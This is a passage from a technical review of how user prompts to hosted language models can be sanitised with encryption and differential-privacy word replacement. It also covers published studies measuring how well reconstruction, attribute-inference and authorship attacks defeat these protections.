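For a name, a bank card number or a social security number, the model usually needs only a value in the right format. The program encrypts these values with a key that stays on the user's side, in a way that preserves their format, so one nine-digit social security number becomes another. It then decrypts any of these values that appear in the reply. But the answer may depend on the size of an age or salary, so the program replaces it with a nearby number drawn under metric differential privacy.

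In an example from Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, a user writes that Adam earns $80,000 and Bob earns $60,000, and asks who earns more. The hosted model receives a version in which Jane earns $82,744 and Will earns $58,634. It answers that Jane earns more, and the program changes "Jane" back to "Adam".

The length of the prompt no longer affects the budget. Encryption uses none of it, since its security depends on the key, and the program divides the total ε equally among the numbers. A 200-word prompt with three numbers therefore splits the budget three ways instead of 200. The user can also tell the program how the numbers are related. If a prompt gives someone's age twice and their year of birth once, the program can add noise to the age and calculate the other two values from the result, which uses no more of the budget under the post-processing rule. For numbers, this also solves the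 problem of several values revealing the same fact.

The guarantee weakens as the possible values get further apart. To hide ages up to ten years apart with an ordinary ε of 1, the program uses an ε of 0.1 per year of difference. At that setting, the noise moves the age by about ten years or more on average, which could make advice about a drug dose useless. The limit that helps a user choose a setting comes from the definition of metric differential privacy, not from the paper's main theorem. As printed, the theorem caps the attacker's advantage at a number that is never below 1, and an advantage can't exceed 1 anyway.

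The method works very well when the answer doesn't depend on the exact values. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found that GPT-4o translated sentences with encrypted names almost as accurately as the originals. In a test with 31 questions about facts in a document, all of the hosted model's answers were correct after decryption, compared with 71% when the encryption didn't preserve the format.

Calculations are harder to protect. When GPT-4o answered questions about financial reports with noise added to every number except years, the median error was 40% at ε = 0.1, 4% at ε = 1 and 2% at ε = 2.

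The program leaves the rest of the prompt as written. Its designers say it does not cover secrets that come from context, such as the state of the user's mental health. "Can I drink wine while taking metformin?" contains no name or number, so it would reach the provider unchanged. *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder* (Grötzner and Tippe, 2026) argues that pattern matching and entity detection are fundamentally insufficient when someone can combine clues from the context. Feyisetan and colleagues rejected filters for much the same reason when they designed CMP.

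Encryption also leaves a pattern, because each user has one key and the same name always encrypts to the same result. If "Adam" becomes "Jane" in every prompt, the provider can collect everything the user has written about "Jane" over a year and perhaps work out who that person is.

### More noise for some words than others

A less drastic change is to keep replacing words but protect the sensitive ones more strongly. *Risk-Aware Privacy Preservation for LLM Inference* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a uniform budget gives too little protection to the details that need it most. *NERaseText* (Melo, Miranda and colleagues) uses a detector to find sensitive words and gives them a smaller ε than the rest.

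DynText varies the number of possible replacements. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *DYNTEXT*, aim to give more protection to rare words, which tend to be isolated in the embedding. The program counts how many words lie within a fixed distance of the original, adds noise to the count and rescales it to a number F between 0 and 1. It then draws the replacement from the k words nearest to the original, including the original itself, where

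k = max(1, 20 × (1 − F), rounded down).

A word can have up to 20 candidates in a sparse region but may have only one in a crowded region, in which case the program sends it unchanged at any ε.

The team gave GPT-4 the sanitised openings of texts and asked it to continue them. On medical abstracts at ε = 1, the similarity in meaning between the original opening and the continuation was 0.727 with DynText, compared with 0.693 with CusText+ and 0.737 with no sanitising. An attack using BERT, an older language model, recovered no more than 0.01% of the original words on any of three datasets. But DynText chooses each output word from at most 20 candidates, and the original word is always the most likely choice, so an attacker who assumed that every word was unchanged would be right at least 5% of the time. The low recovery rate therefore reflects the weakness of the attack more than the strength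 of DynText's protection.

One of the two gaps in the privacy proof is that it covers only outputs that both of the compared words can produce. If "aspirin" can become "tablet" but "insulin" can't, an output of "tablet" shows that the original word wasn't "insulin". CusText avoids this within its fixed sets because any word in a set can become any other.

The proof also derives a bound of up to 20 × e^ε, then drops the 20 because it is a constant, which makes the stated guarantee too strong. For example, if the only candidate replacement for "tablet" is itself, while "aspirin" has 20 candidates that include "tablet", then with a replacement budget of 0.5, "tablet" always stays the same and "aspirin" becomes "tablet" about 5% of the time. The output "tablet" is therefore about 20 times as likely when the original word is "tablet" as when it is "aspirin", whereas the stated guarantee allows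 a ratio of at most 1.65.

Applying noise to phrases instead of words also changes how much noise each part of the text receives. In *A Collocation-based Method for Addressing Challenges in Word-level Metric Differential Privacy*, Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes (2024) look for two- and three-word phrases that occur at least four times as often as expected by chance. They train an embedding that contains both words and phrases, then use CMP to replace each phrase as a unit. A single draw could then replace "blood pressure" with another phrase, instead of leaving "blood" in place as a clue to "pressure".

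With a fixed total budget, having fewer units also leaves more for each. The paper's example is "I think, therefore I am", which has six units, counting the comma. With a total budget of 10, each unit gets 1.67. Grouping "I think" and "therefore I" leaves four units, which get 2.5 each.

At a base setting of ε = 10, the average similarity in meaning between sanitised and original texts was 0.74 when noise was applied to phrases and 0.18 when it was applied to single words. Each phrase gets a larger share of the budget, but this explains little of the difference, since similarity was still 0.65 when each phrase got only a single word's share. The two versions used different embeddings, so their ε values aren't comparable. At high budgets, the phrase version also made authors easier to identify.

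Grouping words creates a new gap in the guarantee. Suppose the program treats "high blood pressure" as one unit and "severe joint pain" as three. Two prompts of the same length can then have different numbers of units, and the formula for adding up the budget doesn't cover such pairs.

### What the amount of noise gives away

If a sanitiser chooses each word's budget by looking at the private text, the total guarantee is no longer simply the sum of those budgets, as the earlier example with two yes-or-no answers showed. The amount of noise can also reveal something about the text. Suppose a sanitiser keeps an ordinary word 95% of the time and otherwise picks one of 1,000 others at random. It replaces any sensitive word with a random choice from all 1,001, which would be perfect protection if every word were treated the same way.

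A user writes either "I think I have a cold" or "I think I have HIV", and the provider receives "I think I have a tractor" (ignoring the article). "Cold" turns into "tractor" about once in 20,000 tries and "HIV" about once in 1,000, so this output is 20 times as likely if the user wrote "HIV". If the provider receives "cold" instead, that output is 951 times as likely if the user wrote "cold". The provider can often tell the two words apart because the ordinary word gets so little noise, even though the sensitive word gets the maximum possible.

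A valid guarantee has to use the largest probability ratio between any two words, including pairs in which only one is sensitive. Here ε is at least 6.9, even though it is set to 0 for sensitive words alone. SanText+ reduces the problem by sometimes replacing common words with sensitive ones.

Zhang and colleagues recognise part of this risk, warning that if the program fits the noise to each word, an attacker who notices the size of the noise could learn where the word lies in the embedding. They therefore use 0.5 of DynText's total budget to add noise to the neighbour count. But anyone with a copy of the embedding can count a word's neighbours. The user needs to hide which word they wrote, and the output still reveals something about that because it must come from that word's list.

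Some recent designs take context into account but give up the formal guarantee. *PromptGraph* (Gu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses a local program to estimate how easily a reader could infer private attributes from a prompt. The program masks one phrase at a time and measures how much the estimate falls. In the insulin question, such a test could flag "glucose" and "carbohydrates" as well as "insulin". The program then replaces the riskiest phrases with placeholders, while trying to keep the links between phrases that the hosted model needs.

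In tests by Gu and colleagues, attackers inferred a sensitive attribute about 35% of the time against PromptGraph, 47% to 48% against InferDPT, which replaces words under differential privacy, and 70% against a simpler program that masked only recognisable patterns. Removing PromptGraph's score for contextual clues raised the attackers' success rate from 35% to 56% in the test with Llama. This is good evidence that context matters more than the choice of noise for a single word. But PromptGraph has no ε, and nothing in its design limits how often a better attacker could succeed. Its placeholders also show the provider where the sensitive phrases were.

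## Can a language model recover the original words?

The usual privacy budgets for a whole document are too large to rule out a reconstruction attack, so the evidence has to come from experiments, mainly two studies. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization*, worked out the best guess an attacker could make and tested it with a small language model. Pang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models*, asked large chat models to restore the text. Pang and colleagues report higher recovery rates, but Tong and colleagues' results apply better to private prompts.

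### Attacks that ignore part of the evidence

Earlier tests mostly used three attacks, each of which left out something a provider would know. The embedding inversion attack picks the vocabulary word closest to the noisy one. Against SanText and CusText, this amounts to assuming that the sanitiser changed nothing. The masked-word attack hides each word in turn and has the language model BERT predict it from the surrounding words, without using the noisy word itself. A third attack, Inversion BERT, trains a model on pairs of noisy and original text to turn noisy text back into the original, but it makes no direct use of the sanitiser's known probabilities.

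A weak attack makes a sanitiser look safe, as the BERT attack on DynText did. Tong and colleagues ran several attacks on a collection of questions and passages at ε = 3.2. The masked-word attack and Inversion BERT each recovered less than half as many words as the other attacks.

### The best possible guess

Suppose the provider receives the noisy word y, and call the other noisy words in the sentence c. The best guess at the original is the word x with the highest value of

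Pr[y | x] × Pr[x] × Pr[c | x].

The first factor is the chance that the sanitiser turns x into y, which anyone can calculate from the published program. The second is how common x is in texts of this kind. The third is how likely the other noisy words would be if the original word were x. (Tong and colleagues' version of the third factor also depends on y, but this makes no difference when the sanitiser draws each word independently.)

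No strategy beats guessing the most probable candidate. An attacker who chooses at random among several candidates succeeds with a probability that is a weighted average of the candidates' probabilities, and an average can't exceed its largest term.

For example, suppose the provider receives "Should I skip my aspirin when my glucose is low?" and thinks the user wrote either "aspirin" or "insulin". The following odds are invented:

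- The sanitiser is three times as likely to output "aspirin" if the user wrote "aspirin".
- "Insulin" is twice as common as "aspirin" in questions like this.
- The other words are 20 times as likely to appear around "insulin".

Multiplying these gives odds of 40 to 3 for "insulin", or 93%. Without the context, "aspirin" would lead by 3 to 2.

As in the earlier insulin example, more noise on this one word would not help the user. A completely random replacement would remove the first factor and raise the odds for "insulin" to 40 to 1, a probability of 98%.

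### Testing the rule on sanitised text

A real attacker doesn't know the exact word frequencies in the private texts. Tong and colleagues therefore gave their attacker a "shadow" set of 1,000 sentences, similar to the private ones but not among them, from which to estimate how common each word is. A word that never appears in the shadow set gets a tiny frequency instead of zero, so the attacker can still guess it. Without this adjustment, recovery from film reviews sanitised by SanText+ at ε = 3.2 fell from 84% to 68%.

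The third factor is harder to estimate because c is a whole sequence of words. Tong and colleagues sanitised each shadow sentence 100 times, replaced a noisy word with a guess, and trained BERT to judge whether the guess was the original word. They used BERT's confidence in place of the third factor. To save time, the attack first ranks candidates by the other two factors and passes only the best ten to BERT.

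The team attacked SanText+ and CusText+ on film reviews, news items, Yelp reviews and the collection of questions and passages. For each collection, it sanitised 20,000 private sentences, then tried to recover 3,000 of the words sanitised by CusText+ or 1,000 of those sanitised by SanText+. The full attack took less than 25 minutes per 1,000 words on one graphics processor, so the computing time would hardly deter a provider.

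The attack recovered 50.3% of the sensitive words in film reviews that CusText+ had sanitised at ε = 4. Tong and colleagues put the upper bound at 52.5%. They also report a 46.4% improvement over Inversion BERT, which is a relative gain from about 34% of words to about 50%.

"Sensitive" here means every word that is not a stopword, so most of the recovered words are ordinary film-review vocabulary. The count also includes words the sanitiser happened to leave unchanged, if the attacker guessed they were unchanged.

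### What frequency and context each contribute

With sets of 20 words and ε = 4, CusText leaves a word unchanged at most 28% of the time, so an attacker who assumed that nothing had changed would be right about each word no more often than that. The table compares this limit with Tong and colleagues' results for film reviews.

| What the attacker uses | Words recovered |
|---|---|
| The noisy word alone | at most 28% (calculated) |
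| Noisy word and frequencies from the shadow set | 47.0% |
| Noisy word, shadow frequencies and context | 50.3% |
| Noisy word and frequencies from the private texts themselves | 49.9% |
| Noisy word, private frequencies and context | 52.5% |

Most of the gain comes from word frequencies, and context adds only about three percentage points. With a larger shadow set of 1,600 sentences, the attack recovered 50.6% of the words without context and 50.8% with it. Some of the gain from context may therefore only compensate for estimating word frequencies from too small a sample. Chance can shift any of these rates by about a percentage point.

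Word frequencies help an attacker so much because a few words account for most of what people write. If one word in a set of 20 accounts for half of the set's uses, an attacker who always guesses that word will be right half the time without reading the sanitised text. Lowering ε does not prevent this. On news items at ε = 1, an attacker who assumed that no words had changed recovered less than 9% of them, while Inversion BERT, which can learn frequencies from its training pairs, recovered about three times as many.

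Context helps the attacker more against SanText+ than against CusText. At ε = 2, it raised the upper bound for film reviews by 30.1%. The attack without context recovered 18% of words at that setting, so the same increase would bring recovery to roughly 23%. Context probably helps more here because an attacker facing CusText already knows which 20 words to consider, whereas SanText+ leaves more than 15,000 candidates.

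Recovery from SanText+ also rises steeply with the privacy budget. Without using context, the attack recovered 65% of words from film reviews at ε = 2.8 and 84% at ε = 3.2. It reached 89% on news items. Most of the recovered words had never been changed. Tong and colleagues explain that at large budgets their attack usually guesses that a word is unchanged, as embedding inversion does.

An attack using a better language model could exceed the 52.5% bound. Tong and colleagues calculated an exact limit for attacks that ignore context, but their limit for attacks that use context depends on BERT's estimates of which words fit. Meisenbacher and colleagues also object that the study used BERT instead of a modern generative model and covered only two sanitisers of similar design.

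### Personal names and unfamiliar texts

Most users don't want to hide words like "funny" and "plot", so Tong and colleagues ran a separate test on personal names in Yelp reviews. At ε = 1, the best possible attack without context recovered 41.5% more names than embedding inversion, and the best possible attack with context recovered 96.1% more than Inversion BERT.

These figures are relative gains over attacks that may have recovered few names, so the absolute gains may be small. If a sanitiser left 8% of names unchanged, the most CusText's formula allows at this setting, a 41.5% improvement would mean recovering about 11%. The two gains also have different baselines, so the difference between them doesn't measure what context adds. Both come from upper bounds, which assume that the attacker knows exactly how often each name occurs in the private reviews.

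The attack also depends on having suitable sample text. When Tong and colleagues used film reviews as the shadow set to attack the questions and passages, the attack did only about as well as the older ones. A provider with a large store of other people's prompts would rarely lack suitable text.

### Asking a chat model to restore the text

In their main attack, Pang and colleagues showed a chat model an example of a text before and after sanitising, gave it another sanitised text and asked for the original. This required no frequency counts or trained classifier. They sanitised the texts using CMP with 50-dimensional word vectors. The texts were 284 excerpts from Wikipedia pages about events, each 64 words long, from the WikiMIA collection.

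At ε = 12, the attack succeeded on 91.2% of the texts with GPT-4o and 94.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024. But the attack counted as successful if the model restored at least one name, date, place, number or similar detail that the sanitiser had removed from the text. The software that marked these details recognised 18 kinds, including simple quantities and words such as "second".

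Such a measure gives high scores even when recovery is moderate. On average, GPT-4o restored 46.6% of the missing details in a text. If a text has lost four details and the model has a 46.6% chance of restoring each, it will restore at least one 92% of the time. The table shows both measures for four of the 14 models tested.

| Model | ε = 12: texts with a success | ε = 12: details restored | ε = 8: texts with a success | ε = 8: details restored | ε = 4: texts with a success | ε = 4: details restored |
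|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 56.4% | 77.1% | 26.8% | 9.2% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 91.2% | 46.6% | 65.5% | 16.7% | 6.3% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 82.4% | 31.6% | 59.5% | 12.5% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 62.7% | 18.2% | 38.4% | 6.8% | 3.5% | 0.4% |

Models recover much less as the privacy budget ε shrinks. In a 50-dimensional embedding, CMP adds noise with an average length of about 4 at ε = 12, 6 at ε = 8 and 12.5 at ε = 4. At ε = 4, the best of the 14 models restored only 1.5% of the missing details.

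The models also added many false details that were not in the original text. At ε = 12, about 56% of the details that GPT-4o added matched the original. That share fell to 22% at ε = 8 and less than 1% at ε = 4. An attacker without the original would struggle to tell the correct details from the false ones.

A low success rate doesn't necessarily mean the text is private. Pang and colleagues also tried DP-Prompt, which paraphrases the whole text. With DP-Prompt at its lowest temperature setting, GPT-4o succeeded on only 8.8% of the paraphrases, because most of the names and dates were still in place and there was little to restore.

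### How much the models already knew

One of the WikiMIA texts describes the 2014 Eurovision Song Contest. At ε = 8, CMP changed "Copenhagen" to "lewisham", "Denmark" to "netherlands" and "59th" to "31st", and replaced most of the winning singer's name. But it left "eurovision song", "2014" and "2013 contest" unchanged. GPT-4 restored the city, the country, the edition number, the singer and the song title.

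The model must have learned who won during training, because skill with language alone can't produce a singer's name from those fragments. Claude 3 Opus also supplied the presenters' names and the semi-final dates, none of which were in the excerpt.

Pang and colleagues chose such texts to study what happens when information that was once public, and so part of a model's training data, later becomes private, for example when someone asserts a right to be forgotten. The makers of the commercial models don't publish their training data, so the team assumed that it included the WikiMIA texts, which is reasonable for Wikipedia pages on well-known events.

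The team did test unseen texts, but only with smaller open models, which it first trained on pairs of sanitised and original text. The best of these, OPT-6.7B, did only slightly better on text it had already seen. At ε = 12, it restored 19.5% of the missing details in Wikipedia text from its training data and 17.5% in Wikipedia text it had never seen. At ε = 8, the figures were 10.0% and 8.5%.

Memory of the training data may still have helped GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which restored far more details than OPT did, because larger models tend to remember more. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not determine whether the training data played a crucial role. An experiment with text written after a model's release could help settle this without access to the training data.

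Another result suggests that memory helped GPT-4 recover the original words. In the Wikipedia test at ε = 8, it was better at restoring direct identifiers, such as people's names, than indirect ones, such as addresses. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* scrambled letters instead of words in medical records and found that names were much harder to restore than ordinary words. The two kinds of noise are not directly comparable, but memory could explain the difference, because a model is more likely to know the name of a Eurovision winner than that of a hospital patient.

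### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated either study with a model from 2026. Researchers still often use older models as attackers. For example, *Ask in the Crowd* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) tested a defence that hides the real query among invented ones. Its language-model attacker, GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, picked the real query out of ten candidates 23% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

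The closest test of a newer model comes from *SpliTEE* (2026), which adds noise to a model's internal vectors instead of to words. One attack converted the vectors into rough text, and GPT-5.4 then tried to repair it. Without noise, the repair raised the share of correct tokens from 72% to 89%. With noise, the share rose only from 13% to 15%, and some of those matches were probably common words that any two prompts might share. But GPT-5.4 had instructions not to add new information, so it could not fill gaps from general knowledge as freely as a provider's model could.

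Pang and colleagues' comparison of models also suggests that a better model recovers the most extra details when the sanitised text still contains plenty of evidence. At ε = 12, Claude 3 Opus restored 57% of the missing details and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku restored 24%. At ε = 4, they restored 1.5% and 0.5%. Current models would therefore probably beat the 2024 results at ε = 8 or 12, perhaps by a wide margin, and improve less at ε = 4. But this is a guess based on old models, and the formal guarantee for a 64-word text at ε = 4 is too loose to support it.

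### Private prompts that nobody has published

A model can't have memorized a prompt that has never left the user's device, so the Wikipedia results probably overstate how well a provider could recover the name of the user's doctor or the details of a family dispute. They are a better guide to prompts that mention public facts. A question about a famous court case or a pasted news article gives the model the same kind of help as the Eurovision text did.

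Tong and colleagues' attack doesn't require the model to have seen the text. A provider knows the sanitiser's probabilities and can count words in far more than 1,000 sentences of other users' prompts. Its language models are also much better than BERT at judging which words fit a context. Recovering about half of the common words at CusText+'s ε = 4 looks like a cautious estimate of what a determined provider could do. Short prompts are harder to recover because they provide less context.

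Rare words are harder to predict. The best-guess rule favours common words, so an attacker who ignores context will often miss the name of an unusual drug, even while recovering half of all words. An attacker who uses context can recover the name if the prompt also describes the symptoms that the drug treats. Some sanitisers also tend to leave rare words unchanged, and the provider can then read them directly.

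Recovery also depends on how predictable the text is. *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026) attacked a system that splits a language model between two machines and sends internal vectors from one to the other without adding noise. The attack recovered every token of clinical notes that followed a template, but only 63% of Wikipedia text. A prompt that follows a standard form may be similarly easy to reconstruct.

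The predictable wording in a form is rarely the private part. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model*, Yoon, Park and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct medical questions about fictional patients from noisy vectors. One question described a 27-year-old man with chronic pancreatitis and diabetes. The attack produced a question with the same structure about a 28-year-old woman with asthma. Across the test set, it recovered about 10% of the symptoms and 1% of the past conditions. A score based on matching words would count the shared template as a success even though the attack got the patient wrong.

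But a provider may not need to recover many words. Suppose a prompt contains three words that would each reveal the diagnosis, and the provider has an independent 50% chance of recovering each. It has a one in eight chance of recovering all three, but a seven in eight chance of recovering at least one. It won't always know which guesses are right, although the best-guess rule also gives the probability that each guess is correct.

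The user's own history can also help a model recover the original words. If someone asked about insulin last week without a sanitiser, a noisy drug name in this week's prompt is much more likely to have been "insulin". Tests by Pang et al. on Enron emails show a similar effect. After training on other emails from the company, some models filled in colleagues' surnames when the noise had left only their first names. A provider with years of unprotected conversations from the same account would have comparable material.

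## Can the writer still be identified?

An attacker doesn't have to recover a prompt's original words to identify who wrote it. Writers differ in sentence length, punctuation and topic, and a sanitiser that replaces words one at a time leaves much of this unchanged.

### What survives when the words change

One of the Enron emails in *The Double-edged Sword* shows how much of the original text can survive. Meisenbacher and colleagues ran it through CMP at their strictest setting, and the output is gibberish. However, the closing question, "how's things?", is still a question after becoming "colorado's pesticides?" All six words with an apostrophe kept their endings, so "we'd" became "voyeur'd" and "i've" became "leagues've". The writer's spelling of birthday, "b-day", came through both times, as did the name of Bolinas, a small town in California.

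Sanitising also preserves word order. Mattern and colleagues point out that someone who favours subordinate clauses will still have long sentences after sanitising, and that earlier researchers had identified authors from grammatical structure alone. Noise obscures that structure when it replaces a noun with a verb, but at ε = 10, CMP changed the part of speech of only about 8% of test words.

Programs that identify authors use features of this kind. Zhang and Zhang (2026) list twelve in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* and give them to a language model to help it compare two articles. A word-by-word sanitiser preserves average sentence length if it leaves the full stops unchanged. It may also preserve the number of punctuation marks, and it preserves the number of stopwords if it exempts them. The noise changes other features, such as the share of words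 that occur only once.

Evidence from small writing habits accumulates quickly. Suppose one writer ends 10% of sentences with an exclamation mark and another ends 1% that way (the figures are invented). If each sentence is independent, the first writer is about 510 times as likely as the second to produce a ten-sentence prompt in which three sentences end with exclamation marks. If the sanitiser doesn't alter punctuation, that ratio is the same at every ε.

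The metric methods also keep the general topic by design, so someone who often asks about beekeeping and tax law will still stand out after the method replaces "beekeeping" with "gardening".

### Ten reviewers and two attackers

Mattern and colleagues ran the first strong test of whether these traces are enough to identify the writer. They argued that earlier evaluations had used weak attackers, such as one that only counted four-character sequences, and had almost never let the attacker study the sanitiser's output.

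The experiment used 10,000 reviews by the ten most prolific reviewers on the film site IMDb and 15,729 by the ten most prolific on Yelp. Two classifiers based on BERT then predicted the author of each sanitised review. The static attacker was trained on the original reviews, and the adaptive attacker on reviews that had been through the same sanitiser. Anyone with a copy of the sanitiser can produce this second kind of training data.

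The table gives Matthews correlations, where 1 means every prediction is right and 0 means they are no better than guessing. If the ten authors were equally common, 0.90 would mean naming the right one about 91% of the time. The sentiment columns show how well a classifier trained on the altered text could tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones.

| Text | IMDb author, static | IMDb author, adaptive | IMDb sentiment | Yelp author, static | Yelp author, adaptive | Yelp sentiment |
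|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| CMP, ε = 12 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| CMP, ε = 10 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| CMP, ε = 8 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| CMP, ε = 6 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Paraphrase | 0.19–0.22 | 0.62–0.66 | 0.40–0.43 | 0.22–0.38 | 0.35–0.39 | 0.30–0.33 |

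On IMDb at ε = 10, the adaptive attacker scores 0.90, while the static attacker scores only 0.28. The noise made the reviews look unfamiliar to the static attacker's classifier, which had seen only clean text, but it removed little of what distinguishes one author from another. Since a provider can run the sanitiser itself, protection should be judged by the adaptive score.

Stronger noise hides the writers better, but it also makes the text much less useful for sentiment classification. At ε = 6 on IMDb, the adaptive attacker kept 59% of its original score while the sentiment classifier kept only 31%, so the noise removed more of the reviewer's opinion than of the clues to their identity. On Yelp, the two scores fell by similar proportions.

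Paraphrasing with GPT-2 gave a better trade-off. On IMDb it hid authors slightly less well than CMP at ε = 6 but preserved nearly twice as much of the sentiment. CMP needs an ε between 8 and 10 to preserve a similar amount, and the adaptive attacker then scores 0.79 to 0.90. A paraphrase can change sentence length and word order, which probably explains much of the difference. However, these paraphrases have no meaningful formal guarantee.

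The team also tested a word-level method with a much smaller vocabulary of about 10,000 words, which contained no stopwords. The method left any word outside this vocabulary unchanged. On IMDb, the adaptive attacker scored 0.97 or 0.98 at every budget, and even the static attacker scored at least 0.87. Sanitisers that leave common words alone to keep the text readable may therefore still leave the writer identifiable, although many of the words this method left unchanged were not stopwords.

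These attackers had an easy task in some respects. They chose among ten people and had, on average, at least 1,000 reviews from each. They could use topic as well as style, for example if one person mostly reviewed horror films. Few attackers have such a short list of suspects, although an employer trying to work out which member of a small team wrote something might.

### When a language model tidies the text

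Meisenbacher and colleagues studied how using a language model to try to undo the noise affects authorship identification. They sanitised 17,295 Yelp reviews by ten authors, 12,283 Enron emails by 28 senders and 709 mental health posts by 50 people, using CMP, Mahalanobis, SanText+ and 1-Diffractor. All texts in a collection had the same document budget, so the ε values below apply to a text of average length.

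Their attacker knows the sanitiser, its budget and the kind of text. The attacker sanitises three example texts, shows a language model the before-and-after pairs, and asks it to reconstruct a coherent original of the same length for each target text. The team used GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. It ran the last two only on the emails and mental health posts, and not with SanText+. The team then used static and adaptive classifiers, trained on 90% of the texts, to try to identify who wrote each text.

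The table shows the percentage of texts that each attacker attributed correctly, before and after GPT-4o mini rewrote them. On the original texts, the attacker identified the author of 95% of Yelp texts and 38% of Enron texts. Always guessing the most prolific author would be right for about 17% and 8%.

| Sanitised text | Static, before | Static, after | Adaptive, before | Adaptive, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
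| Yelp, CMP, ε = 1 | 20.2 | 11.3 | 73.5 | 25.6 |
| Yelp, CMP, ε = 20 | 55.9 | 52.5 | 84.0 | 76.5 |
| Yelp, SanText+, ε = 1 | 43.2 | 32.8 | 82.9 | 68.6 |
| Yelp, 1-Diffractor, ε = 0.1 | 46.9 | 59.1 | 88.4 | 80.8 |
| Enron, CMP, ε = 1 | 7.0 | 9.9 | 20.9 | 12.7 |
| Enron, CMP, ε = 20 | 14.7 | 29.5 | 33.3 | 31.2 |
| Enron, SanText+, ε = 1 | 7.3 | 17.6 | 16.5 | 17.5 |
| Enron, 1-Diffractor, ε = 1 | 13.0 | 32.3 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

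In the first row, the adaptive attacker named the right reviewer 73.5% of the time, even though CMP left almost none of the meaning at that setting. Some of this accuracy may come from short reviews, which get a larger ε per word. The rest probably comes from traces such as length and punctuation.

Rewriting helps the static attacker and hurts the adaptive one. The static attacker has trained only on ordinary English, and rewriting turns the noisy text back into something like it. On the Enron emails, this raised the static attacker's score at every setting, whichever language model did the rewriting. But rewriting also smooths out odd punctuation and changes the text's length, despite the instruction to keep the length the same, and the adaptive attacker had been relying on such clues. After rewriting, the two attackers' scores on the emails are close. For 1-Diffractor at ε = 1, the gap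 fell from 23 percentage points to 3.

The scores also depend on the choice of model. For the Yelp reviews in the first row, Gemini 2.0 Flash lowered the adaptive score to 34.7% but raised the static one to 23.5%. The results for Mahalanobis were mostly within a few points of those for CMP.

The fall from 73.5% to 25.6%, apparently a large gain in privacy, was measured on rewritten reviews that were of little use. Rewriting had raised their average similarity to the originals only from 0.17 to 0.24, and a sentiment classifier did no better on them than it would have by calling every review positive. GPT-4o mini turned the email about a birthday weekend into an account of guests at a "prosciutto party". Where the text kept most of its meaning, as with CMP at ε = 20, rewriting lowered the adaptive score by only 7.5 points on Yelp and 2 points on Enron.

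Recovering the meaning of a sanitised text can also make it easier to match with a copy of the original. Meisenbacher and colleagues ranked all the sanitised reviews by similarity to each original and recorded how far down the list the correct one was. A random order would put it halfway down on average. With 1-Diffractor at ε = 0.1, it was 5.8% of the way down, and after GPT-4o mini rewrote the sanitised reviews, it was only 2.0% of the way down. This would matter to someone who had posted nearly the same question on a public forum under their own name.

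The mental health posts provide almost no evidence about whether sanitising a post hides its writer. The test set had about 70 posts, and even on the original text the attacker scored only 23.9%, which it could have achieved by always naming the most frequent author. A low score on sanitised posts therefore doesn't show that the sanitiser protected anyone.

### Rewriting has to come before sending

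Meisenbacher and colleagues suggest that users of these methods use the attack as a defence. They advise sanitising the text at a reasonably low ε, having several language models rewrite it, measuring the privacy and usefulness of each version, and releasing only the best rewrite.

They had in mind an organisation that wants to publish a collection of texts. The order of the steps matters just as much for a prompt. If the user sends the sanitised text and a model rewrites it afterwards, the provider still holds the unrewritten version and can use whichever attack works better. For Yelp reviews with CMP at ε = 1, the attack then scores 73.5% instead of 25.6%. Rewriting the text with GPT-4o mini has the same flaw, because OpenAI receives the unrewritten version.

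The rewriting model therefore has to run on the user's own device. Llama and Gemma, which anyone can download, did the rewriting about as well as GPT-4o mini. On the Enron emails with CMP at ε = 1, Llama lowered the adaptive attacker's score from 20.9% to 10.3%, and Gemma lowered it to 11.0%. But Llama has 70 billion parameters and Gemma has 27 billion, which is too many for most phones and laptops, and the team did not test smaller models.

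Rewriting the sanitised prompt locally doesn't weaken the formal guarantee, because of the post-processing rule. But if the program takes its example pairs from the user's earlier prompts, unprotected private text could end up in the output, so the examples should come from public sources.

An individual user would also struggle to follow the advice about measurement. An organisation with thousands of texts by known authors can train an attacker and see how often it succeeds, but someone with one prompt has to trust settings tested on other people's writing. The differences between Yelp and Enron show how poorly such results can transfer.

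### Guessing age, place and occupation

A reader who can't name the writer may still learn a lot about them. In 2024 Staab and colleagues showed that language models can infer details such as income, gender, occupation and location from what people write online, a result that Paudel and colleagues build on. A mention of a local tram line or a school-leaving exam can be enough to infer a detail the writer never stated.

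Word-level sanitisation changes some of these clues and preserves others. Replacing "Leeds" with "Sheffield" hides the city but not the part of England. An emoji that the sanitiser doesn't recognise may pass through unchanged at any ε. Replacing an emoji could mislead the reader. In an example from Paudel and colleagues, a male emoji becomes a female one and the reader confidently infers the wrong gender.

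Several such details together can identify someone. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that postcode, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87% of the US population.

Suppose a prompt reveals that its writer is a 34-year-old woman who works as a nurse in a town of 20,000. If one resident in 60 is 34, half are women and one in 100 is a nurse, fewer than two people fit. These figures are invented and treated as independent. If the sanitiser leaves the reader unsure which of five similar towns, five ages and four equally common occupations is right, about 170 people fit, which protects the writer much better. But if another prompt from the same person reveals something true of only one person in 100, the number falls back to about two.

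### From ten suspects to thousands

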